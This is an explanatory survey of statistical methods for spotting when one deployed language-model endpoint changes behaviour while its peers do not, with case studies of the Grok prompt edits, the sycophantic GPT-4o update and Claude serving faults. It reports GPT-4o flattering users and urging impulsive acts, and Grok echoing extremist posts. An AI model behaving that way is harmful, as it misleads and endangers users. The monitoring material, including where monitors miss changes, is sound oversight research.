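# Detecting a Sudden Behavioural Change in One Deployed AI System Relative to Its Peers

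## What does it mean for one AI system to change when its peers do not?

Most organisations that use a large language model send text over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sends back the model's answer. An endpoint is the address at which one provider serves one named model, and a popular model may have several endpoints at different companies. An endpoint's behaviour can change overnight while its name, price and uptime stay the same. A local break is a sudden, lasting change in one system's behaviour that comparable systems do not show. The target is the system that an observer checks for a break, its peers are the systems used for comparison, and the fleet is all of them together, including the target.

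Many people rely on deployed AI systems staying the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers build products on an endpoint, researchers expect to be able to repeat their experiments, and regulators who have assessed a system once assume that the provider still serves it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) raises the same worry about safety tests, since a model that passed them at release may not be the same model a month later.

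Comparing last month's answers with today's is not enough to tell whether a system has changed, because an unchanged system's answers also vary and the way they are measured can change too.

### What lies between a user and a model

A deployed AI system is built on its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model processes it. The provider usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see, before the user's text. Sampling settings control how the software picks each next token. Inference software does the arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), and a router sends each request to a particular machine or variant of the model.

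An AI system's answers can change while its name stays the same. The provider may retrain the weights, quantize the model (store its weights with fewer digits to reduce running costs), or switch to faster inference software. Chauvin and colleagues add that some providers might quietly switch to a lighter model at peak hours. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) observe that uptime and response speed don't reveal these changes. An endpoint can pass every health check while the format of its answers shifts enough to break the software that reads them.

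Providers offer pinned versions, which are model names meant to refer to a fixed model, but pinning fixes at most the weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". In that study, a pinned model reasoned before answering on 59% of repeated runs in June, and on every run in the configuration that the researchers later recovered. Users had no setting that controlled the layer that had changed.

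Outside observers mostly can't see what caused a change, and the usual definition of a change doesn't mention the cause. Chauvin and colleagues treat an endpoint on two dates as two systems, which are equivalent only if each possible response to every prompt has the same probability in both. By that standard, a new GPU that alters those probabilities counts as a change, just as a new model does.

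### Why an unchanged system gives varying answers

The definition speaks of probabilities because the answers themselves vary. A language model writes one token at a time. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, a sampling setting. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5, and 0.62 at T = 2. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Two identical requests can produce different tokens at any draw, and their outputs may stay different because the model computes each next token from the text so far, including the tokens already drawn. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how this divergence can lead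 an agent, a system that acts as well as writes, to take a different action.

Most commercial endpoints give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. The main reason, according to the company Thinking Machines Lab (quoted in Willison, 2025), is that the load on the server varies, and the batch size varies with it. A batch is the set of requests, often from different customers, that a server processes together. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the terms. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPU routines split their sums differently for different batch sizes, as *LLM-42* (2026) describes, so the same request can get slightly different scores depending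 on how many others are processed with it.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often batching changes a model's top token. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each text twice alone and then once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs matched on all 32,640 token decisions. Batching changed the top token 62 times (0.19%), always where the two highest scores had been within 0.05 of each other. The effect therefore comes from the arithmetic and is repeatable for a fixed batch shape, though it looks random to a user who cannot see the rest of the batch.

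A difference of one token in five hundred can affect many answers, because answers are long. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between a batch of one and a batch of 32, before the training that the paper proposes as a partial remedy. An endpoint that looks stable in a brief test may still vary with texts of a different length. In the same paper, the effect vanished at every batch size tested when texts were exactly 512 tokens long, but returned at the smaller batch sizes when they were 384 tokens long.

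The underlying probabilities also vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds the variation negligible for tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1 and considerable for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Some providers return logprobs, the logarithms of these probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks, the logprob of a given token varied slightly around an average.

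Engineers know how to write routines whose results do not depend on the batch, and serving software has begun to adopt them, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). But an outside observer cannot count on a provider using them. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the seed, the starting value of the random draws, usually cannot remove variation that arises in a provider's serving system.

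### The additive model

Write y(i,t) for the measurement of system i on date t. It might be the average score that a judge, a language model that grades answers, gives to the system's replies to a fixed set of prompts. Prompts that an observer sends again and again for this purpose are probes. The measurement is then a sum of four parts:

y(i,t) = a(i) + c(t) + d(i)·1[t ≥ τ] + e(i,t)

- a(i) is the usual level of system i. A judge's constant liking for one system's style also ends up here, so it drops out when one compares that system before and after a date. Kaplan relies on this to argue that an imperfect judge can still detect drift, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots.
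- c(t) is the shared component, whatever moves the measurements of all systems by the same amount on date t. A new version of the judge would do it.
- d(i)·1[t ≥ τ] is the local break. The bracket equals 0 before the date τ and 1 from then on, so the term adds nothing at first and d(i) afterwards. For a system that did not break, d(i) is zero.
- e(i,t) is noise, which averages out to zero: random draws, batch effects, the judge's own inconsistency.

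Without the break term, this is the two-way fixed effects model, a standard tool in econometrics described in the survey *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023). The model in *Estimation of the time of change in panel data* (2015) comes closest to the full equation. It includes a common factor, noise, and a shift in each series' mean at an unknown date, but all the series shift on the same date, whereas a local break is a shift in one series.

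Suppose a judge scores the target once a week and the scores are 80, 80, 74 and 74. If we ignore noise and take 80 as the usual level, two explanations fit these scores.

| Week | Target's score | Stricter judge: c(t) | Stricter judge: break term | Worse target: c(t) | Worse target: break term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 74 | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
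| 4 | 74 | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Any combination of a stricter judge and a worse target that produces the same total drop fits equally well, for instance a judge stricter by 2 points and a target worse by 4. In general, adding a number k to c(t) from date τ onwards and subtracting k from d(i) leaves every measurement of the target unchanged. Measuring the target more often or more precisely therefore does not help separate the two effects.

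Comparing the target with a peer helps show whether the judge became stricter or the target became worse. Suppose the peer normally scores 70 and the target 80, and the target falls to 74 in week 3. If the judge became stricter, the peer also falls, to 64, and the gap stays at 10 points. If the target became worse, the peer stays at 70 and the gap shrinks to 4. The difference series is this gap at each date, and it does not contain c(t).

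Researchers in other fields have long faced this problem. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* warns that a time series from a single group can usually be interpreted in more than one way, because other events coincide with the one under study. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes a trial in which respected doctors urged colleagues to prescribe better drugs after heart attacks. Prescribing improved, but it also improved in the control hospitals, which did not receive this intervention.

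In the best real example with language models, the judges are people. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and may vote that both are bad. The study included only models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Of eighteen models that voters had judged often, seventeen seemed to be getting significantly worse when each was analysed by itself. Chen and colleagues then estimated each month's effect from pairs that did not include the model in question and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Nearly all the apparent decline was c(t). After checking the prompts and changes to the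 website, Chen and colleagues attributed it to voters becoming harder to please.

A software judge can change suddenly, because its provider can replace the underlying model without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) concludes that every alarm from a pipeline that uses such a judge could mean either that the product got worse or that the judge changed. An operator who guesses wrong either rolls back a working product or leaves a real fault in place.

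The equation makes the strong assumption that c(t) is the same for every system. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes a new judge version that shifts all scores equally on an underlying scale from one that weighs the criteria differently and so changes the ranking. If a new judge gave more weight to brevity, for example, it would lower the scores of wordy systems but not terse ones, and a wordy target among terse peers would appear to have changed. The 2015 panel model allows for something like this by giving each series its own sensitivity to the common factor, but this requires estimating more quantities.

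### Breaks, drift and standing differences

The bracket in the equation models the break as a step, complete on one date. With drift, the measurement changes gradually, and no single date separates before from after. The Arena votes drifted. For the same pairs of models, the share of "both are bad" votes was 6.5 points above its starting level by December 2023 and 17.8 points above it by August 2024, and no single jump accounts for the rise. A method that looks for steps may miss drift or place a step at a more or less arbitrary point along it.

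A standing difference between two systems does not mean that either has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers. The study tested what providers were serving in the summer of 2024. It did not compare each endpoint with its own earlier behaviour, so it cannot show whether those 11 had changed or had always differed.

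Some endpoints never settle. In November 2025 Leshin and colleagues monitored several providers of the model Kimi-K2, and at one of them nearly every new measurement set off an alarm. It seems more natural to call this a large e(i,t) than a long run of breaks, though Leshin and colleagues concede that the distinction is not clear-cut.

The choice of y also matters a great deal, because an overall average can hide a change in one component. In the moral-judgment study mentioned above, one component of the model's bias halved between June and August while a related component stayed exactly the same.

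### The vocabulary of testing

Every series of measurements varies because of noise, so an observer needs a way to decide when a movement is too large to be noise. The test starts with the null hypothesis, which assumes that nothing changed and that both sets of measurements come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis, but the p-value is not the probability that the system is unchanged.

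A permutation test calculates the p-value with very few assumptions. Suppose three scores from before a date are 79, 80 and 81, and three from after it are 74, 75 and 76. The averages differ by 5. If nothing changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and any other way of dividing the six scores into two groups of three was just as likely. There are 20 ways to do this. Only the real division and the one that swaps the two groups give a difference of 5 or more, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three scores on each side, the p-value cannot be smaller than this, however large the drop. With ten scores on each side there are 184,756 divisions, and in practice a program tries a random selection. Both Chauvin and colleagues and Leshin and colleagues build their monitoring on this test.

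A statistical test applied to the target system alone will produce a small p-value as readily for a change shared with its peers as for a change in the target only. Shared movements also distort the estimate of the noise. Chen and colleagues found that votes cast in the same week tended to rise and fall together. Ignoring this would have made the margin of error on their main trend less than half its proper size.

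A false alarm is a reported break in a system that did not change. An observer who reports a break whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm in about one of every twenty comparisons of an unchanged system. Repeating the test makes a false alarm much more likely. When Li re-ran an ordinary test at that level after each new observation, it eventually gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

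In a null test, or A/A test, the observer compares an unchanged system with itself to measure how much difference noise alone produces. Kaplan asks what to make of a report that a model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. One can conclude little from it without knowing how much two runs of the same model would differ.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real change. It rises with the size of the change and the number of measurements, and falls as noise increases, so a claim that nothing changed means little unless the test's power is known. Gao and colleagues' test reached a median power of 77.4% for a range of alterations to a model, using an average of ten answers per prompt, so it would typically miss such an alteration about once in four or five attempts.

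When a system is measured repeatedly, low statistical power lengthens the detection delay, which is the time between a change and the alarm it causes. Leshin and colleagues altered a model on their own server while their monitor measured it every hour. Replacing the model with one from another family set off an alarm at the next measurement, as did quantization. The monitor took 18 measurements to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

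## What unannounced changes have deployed systems undergone?

The best-documented changes in deployed AI systems are those that a company later explained publicly, usually after users complained. Outside monitoring has found other likely changes, but a company can give the cause, the dates, and sometimes the share of requests affected, details that outside measurements don't include. However, companies have a reputation to protect, and outsiders can check few of the details in their accounts.

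### Grok's altered instructions, 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers its chatbot Grok as a chat assistant and as @grok, which replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network X. Three times in 2025, a change at xAI altered the instructions Grok received before a user's text.

In February, users of X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users could detect the change without a statistical test because xAI left the system prompt open to inspection.

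On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed @grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The bot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, such as a baseball player's salary (Platformer, *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*). The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain them. It said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the company's review process (VentureBeat, *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*). xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and to have staff watch for bad answers around the clock.

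The third incident lasted 16 hours. According to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July brought outdated instructions back into use. One of these was to reflect the tone of the post @grok was answering, and @grok echoed extremist posts, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the problem the next morning. Its engineers then found the lines responsible by testing @grok with parts of the instructions removed.

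Other reports point to an earlier change. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the weekend of 4 July xAI added an instruction to its published prompt not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI removed that instruction on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But xAI blamed different lines in its statement, and Willison found that one of them was missing from xAI's published prompt history. The published prompts were therefore an incomplete record, and the two explanations imply different start dates for the trouble. A daily series of test answers from @grok could have helped decide between them.

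xAI's statements, as the press quoted them, contain no count of the replies or users affected and no comparison with other chatbots.

### Could probes of the developer API have seen the Grok changes?

Most monitoring tools send their probes to a developer API, the interface through which other companies' programs call a model. xAI says the prompts it publishes are for its chat assistant and the bot on X. Developers who call the API can write their own system prompt, as in a Grok 4 example in the documentation of Cloudflare, which relays such calls. xAI said the cause of the July incident was "independent of the underlying language model", in the post quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

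Probes of the API would therefore very probably have shown no change in any of the three incidents. This is an inference from how the parts fit together, and xAI does not seem to have confirmed it. It is awkward for anyone monitoring AI systems, because xAI's models ought to be among the easiest to track, since all those available through the API return logprobs, as Chauvin and colleagues note.

An observer would have had to question @grok on X to catch these changes. In May, many ordinary questions would have been enough. In July, a neutral question in a new thread might have drawn a normal answer, since much of the bad behaviour depended on what other people had written in the thread.

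### The sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the weights of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI had expected the difference to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 while keeping the name. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million across all models.

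OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a tentative explanation. In reinforcement learning, training software rates a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that rated well. OpenAI had added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main rating that had kept sycophancy in check.

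The tests before launch covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the new version anyway. An outside monitor that scored only mathematics or code would probably have missed the change too.

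By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. An observer who sent probes every Wednesday would have measured only the old version, on 23 and 30 April. Daily probes would have found a change spread over two days, a partial correction and a return to normal, instead of the single step in the additive model.

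OpenAI describes all of this as a change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so probing the API might not have detected it here either. Neither of the company's two posts compares ChatGPT with other systems during those days.

### Faults in the machinery behind Claude, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users started to report a problem with Anthropic's Claude models that the company took weeks to find. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three separate faults in the systems that run the models. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

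| Fault | Models | Start | End on Anthropic's own service | Cloud platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router sends requests to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix began 4 September, complete by 16 September | Bedrock at most 0.18% of requests, Vertex AI under 0.0004% |
| Stray characters, such as Thai words in English answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (both Opus models), 2 September (Sonnet 4) | No effect |
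| Software sometimes discards the likeliest next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | No effect |

At first, the routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests there, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during this period. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports conflicted.

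The third fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Before drawing the next token, the software narrows the choice to the most probable ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate routine for this, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until August 2025, when engineers fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. Ordinary batch effects look similar from outside, but they only change the choice between tokens with nearly equal scores.

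Users noticed these faults before the company detected them in testing. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only when the complaints became more frequent and persistent in late August. Its evaluations had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a short notice the company had published about faults it had fixed. The notice gives 5 September as the end of the Haiku 3.5 problem, while the later report gives 4 September, so even a company's own dates may be off by a day.

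*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) states that these bugs remained undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. This is accurate, but the 16% figure describes a single hour at the end of August. For most of the weeks before anyone found the routing fault, it affected around 1 request in 125.

### Why a serious fault can barely move an average

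A fault that spoils only some requests gets diluted in the average over all of them. If a share p of requests goes wrong, and those requests fail more often than the rest by δ percentage points, the overall failure rate rises by

p × δ

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose that 10% of normal requests fail and 40% of misrouted ones do. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the overall failure rate would be 0.84 × 10% + 0.16 × 40% = 14.8%, a rise of 4.8 percentage points. In early August, when 0.8% were misrouted, the rise would be 0.24 points.

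These numbers determine how many probes an observer needs. A common rule of thumb is to look for a difference of at least two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the random error in that difference. A rise of 4.8 points reaches this threshold with about 375 requests before the change and 375 after it. A rise of 0.24 points needs about 126,000 on each side, and a test of that size would still miss the change about half the time. The calculation assumes that requests go wrong independently. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so an observer who sent probes in long conversations would have needed more.

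Checking directly for stray characters could have helped detect them. Thai words almost never appear in answers to English questions, so a handful of them is suspicious even if the average quality score hasn't moved. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

The choice of peers would also have mattered. Sonnet 4 on Vertex AI was close to an ideal peer for Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service because it was the same model and almost none of its requests were misrouted. The gap between the two would have shown nearly all of the 4.8 points. Other Claude models on Anthropic's service would have been worse peers. Between 25 and 28 August, the stray characters affected Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, so an observer who compared only those three could have mistaken the fault for a shared change, such as a stricter judge.

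### Changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its production systems. In spring 2026 users again complained that Claude had got worse, and the company again took weeks to find out why. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes, all in the software around the models.

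On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. This setting governs how long the model thinks before it answers. Users had complained about long waits, and quality fell only slightly in the company's tests. Anthropic explained the decision in a message inside the product, so the change was not really unannounced. Most users kept the new default, however, and many found the tool less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

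The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it took each step. To save costs, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it at every later turn in the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. When engineers tried to reproduce it, an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. They took over a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

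On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between actions to 25. It had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the line on 20 April. Opus 4.7 had gone live on the same day as the line, which would have made it hard for an outsider to separate the effects of the two changes.

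Anthropic does not say how many users were affected, but it does say that the API was unaffected, which makes the API a useful peer. An observer who gave the same tasks to Claude Code and to the same model through the API might have seen performance drop only in Claude Code. Probes of the API alone would have shown no change. Even a probe sent through Claude Code would have missed the memory bug unless the session had first been idle for an hour, and there is little reason to build such a long wait into most monitoring programs.

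### Studies that compared two dates

Researchers had been looking for such changes since 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reported large changes on several tasks. They also repeated the same questions to the same version, and its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Kaplan calls this the closest published counterpart to his own null test.

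The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the common reading of the study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou as evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse. The study counted a programming answer as a success only if the code ran exactly as the model returned it. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and these stop the whole answer from running even if the code inside them is correct. A lower score on this task therefore did not show that the model had become worse at programming.

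The objection is about how to interpret the change, and the evidence that a change occurred still stands. Software that ran GPT-4's answers directly would have broken in June whether or not the model's ability had declined. Monitoring should therefore record formatting and correctness separately.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came closer to an ordinary customer's situation. According to Kaplan's summary, they tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a single API name that OpenAI can point at a newer version without notice. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests. Kaplan objects that no study in this line of work, including this one, reports the smallest difference it could reliably detect.

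As Kaplan describes them, neither study had a suitable peer for comparison. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured two models, but OpenAI had issued new versions of both, so neither was a fixed reference for the other. Kaplan mentions no second system in Kirgis and colleagues' study. If they measured only ChatGPT-5, the reversal could be partly due to a change during those two months in whatever they used to score the conversations.

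## How is behaviour measured so that a change shows?

Detecting a sudden change requires repeating the same measurement for months, so the measurement's price matters as much as its sensitivity. Chauvin and colleagues report that Jacob Phillips's DailyBench project ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day, but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have since found measurements that cost less than a dollar a year and detect almost any change to a model, though they show little about what changed. Having a judge label the answers to hundreds of questions shows much more about what changed, but it costs far more and misses small changes.

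### Logprob tracking

An ordinary answer shows only which token the model sampled, not how probable it was. Suppose the probability of one token rises from 0.30 to 0.33. An observer who can only count the token's appearances needs about 1,900 answers from before the change and 1,900 from after it for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the endpoint returns log probabilities (logprobs), one answer from each period is enough to show the token's logprob rising from −1.20 to −1.11. The only noise is slight fluctuation from batching and hardware.

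Chauvin and colleagues built a method on this, which they call logprob tracking. The observer sends the letter "x", asks for one token of output, and repeats the request N times in each of two periods. Endpoints return only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens, so a token may be missing from some responses. The observer then gives it the lowest logprob in that response, since its true value cannot be higher. The next step is to average each token's logprob within each period and compare the averages:

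S = (1/n) Σ |ā(i,1) − ā(i,2)|

Here ā(i,1) and ā(i,2) are the average logprobs of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of distinct tokens seen in either period. If three tokens average −0.70, −1.20 and −2.00 before a date and −0.72, −1.10 and −2.30 after it, then S = (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.30)/3 = 0.14. A permutation test, which shuffles the 2N responses between the two periods, tests whether 0.14 is large for this endpoint.

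One letter is enough because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, which affects its answers to unrelated prompts too. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of different lengths and found the longer ones only slightly better. The method misses changes that don't affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, and the first token might not change at all. Chauvin and colleagues think such changes are rare.

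Logprob tracking costs $0.14 a year when it sends one request per round and one round an hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At the same prices and hourly rate, Chauvin and colleagues put the yearly cost of Model Equality Testing at $146 and that of a set of 100 algebra questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU at $332. Their standard test compares ten old rounds with ten new ones, so an observer has to wait ten hours after a change for a full set of new responses.

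Access to logprobs is a bigger obstacle than price. On OpenRouter, which forwards requests to more than 60 providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned logprobs. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 logprobs per token in March 2025, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none. This method therefore could not have caught the faults in Claude that summer.

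Access can also change. Cai and colleagues listed the provider Nebius as returning no logprobs, yet Chauvin and colleagues were tracking 36 of its endpoints later that year. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for requests sent through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the prices above, this would raise the cost of sending one request an hour to only about $1.70 a year.

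The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. The exception is LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step, and Chauvin and colleagues had trouble detecting it with any of the methods they tried.

S has no fixed relation to what users care about. It can't distinguish new weights from new graphics processors, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge. On one endpoint they tracked, the text of the returned tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

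### Border inputs

Most endpoints don't return logprobs, but some prompts make a tiny change visible in the answer itself. In their second paper, Chauvin and colleagues use the term "border inputs" for these prompts, where two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, for the highest score. B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) uses border inputs to detect changes and needs only the first token of each answer.

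How clearly a change shows depends on the sampling temperature. In a model with two possible tokens, a small change to the weights might raise the first token's score by 0.01. The table gives that token's probability before and after the change, both when the two scores start out equal and when the first starts out ahead by 1.

| Temperature | Scores equal before the change | First token ahead by 1 |
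|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

When a model's two most likely next tokens are tied, it picks each about half the time. At a low temperature, a change of 0.01 in one token's score makes the model pick the same token almost every time. If one token is already ahead, the model picks it every time both before and after the change, so the output looks the same.

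Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tokens. For two tokens, their signal-to-noise ratio simplifies to

SNR² = p(1 − p) × Δ² / T²

where p is the probability of the first token and Δ is the rate at which the gap between the two scores moves as the weights change. If the scores are tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 and the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. If the first token leads by a gap g, then 1 − p is roughly exp(−g/T), which shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. The proof needs one condition, that the change moves the tied scores relative to one another, and nearly every possible change to the weights does so.

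The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) limits how well any test can detect a change. If an observer accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, the best possible test misses a small change in the weights with probability Φ(1.64 − ε√n × SNR), where ε is the size of the change, n is the number of answers, assumed to be large, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A higher SNR therefore makes a miss less likely, as does a larger change or more answers.

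Exact ties between two scores are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to the same small run-to-run fluctuations that disturb logprobs. To find prompts that produce ties, the observer sends very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the endpoint allows, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two tokens are equally likely, three samples have a 75% chance of including both. A rough calculation in the paper shows that three is the best number of samples per prompt as long as fewer than 75% of the candidate prompts are border inputs.

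This search took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues tried up to 2,000 candidate prompts per endpoint and found at least one border input on 76% of 131 endpoints, about three times the share of OpenRouter endpoints that return logprobs. They excluded free and expensive endpoints. The figure rises to 78% when endpoints where the model must reason first are included, though reasoning uses extra tokens. At two of the endpoints, the provider hid the reasoning, so the first token was not visible.

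The basic test compares the sets of tokens seen in the two periods and reports a change if any token appears in only one of them. Suppose that k tokens are tied, each with probability 1/k, and the observer collects n₁ answers before and n₂ after. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

The probability of missing a change in the set of tied tokens is at most p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂, where p₁ is the share of tokens in the old set that are still possible and p₂ is the share of tokens in the new set that were possible before.

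Chauvin and colleagues use 50 answers as the reference and three for each later check. In the most common case, a tie between two tokens collapses to one of them. Then p₁ is 1/2 and p₂ is 1, and the chance of a miss is negligible, at most 1 in 2^50. But the basic test on a single prompt would raise a false alarm in 25% of checks, because three answers from an unchanged tie all match as often as three coin tosses do. Ten later answers would reduce this to 0.2%.

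Chauvin and colleagues use five border inputs and a graded score in their experiments. For each prompt, they compute the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares of the answers, and then average it over the prompts. If two tokens each had a 50% share of the reference answers and all three new answers are the same, the distance is 0.5. When all five prompts are even ties, an average of 0.5 requires every set of three answers to be unanimous, which happens by chance about once in 1,024 checks. An hourly monitor would still get that score by chance eight or nine times a year, so a single high score is weak evidence of a change.

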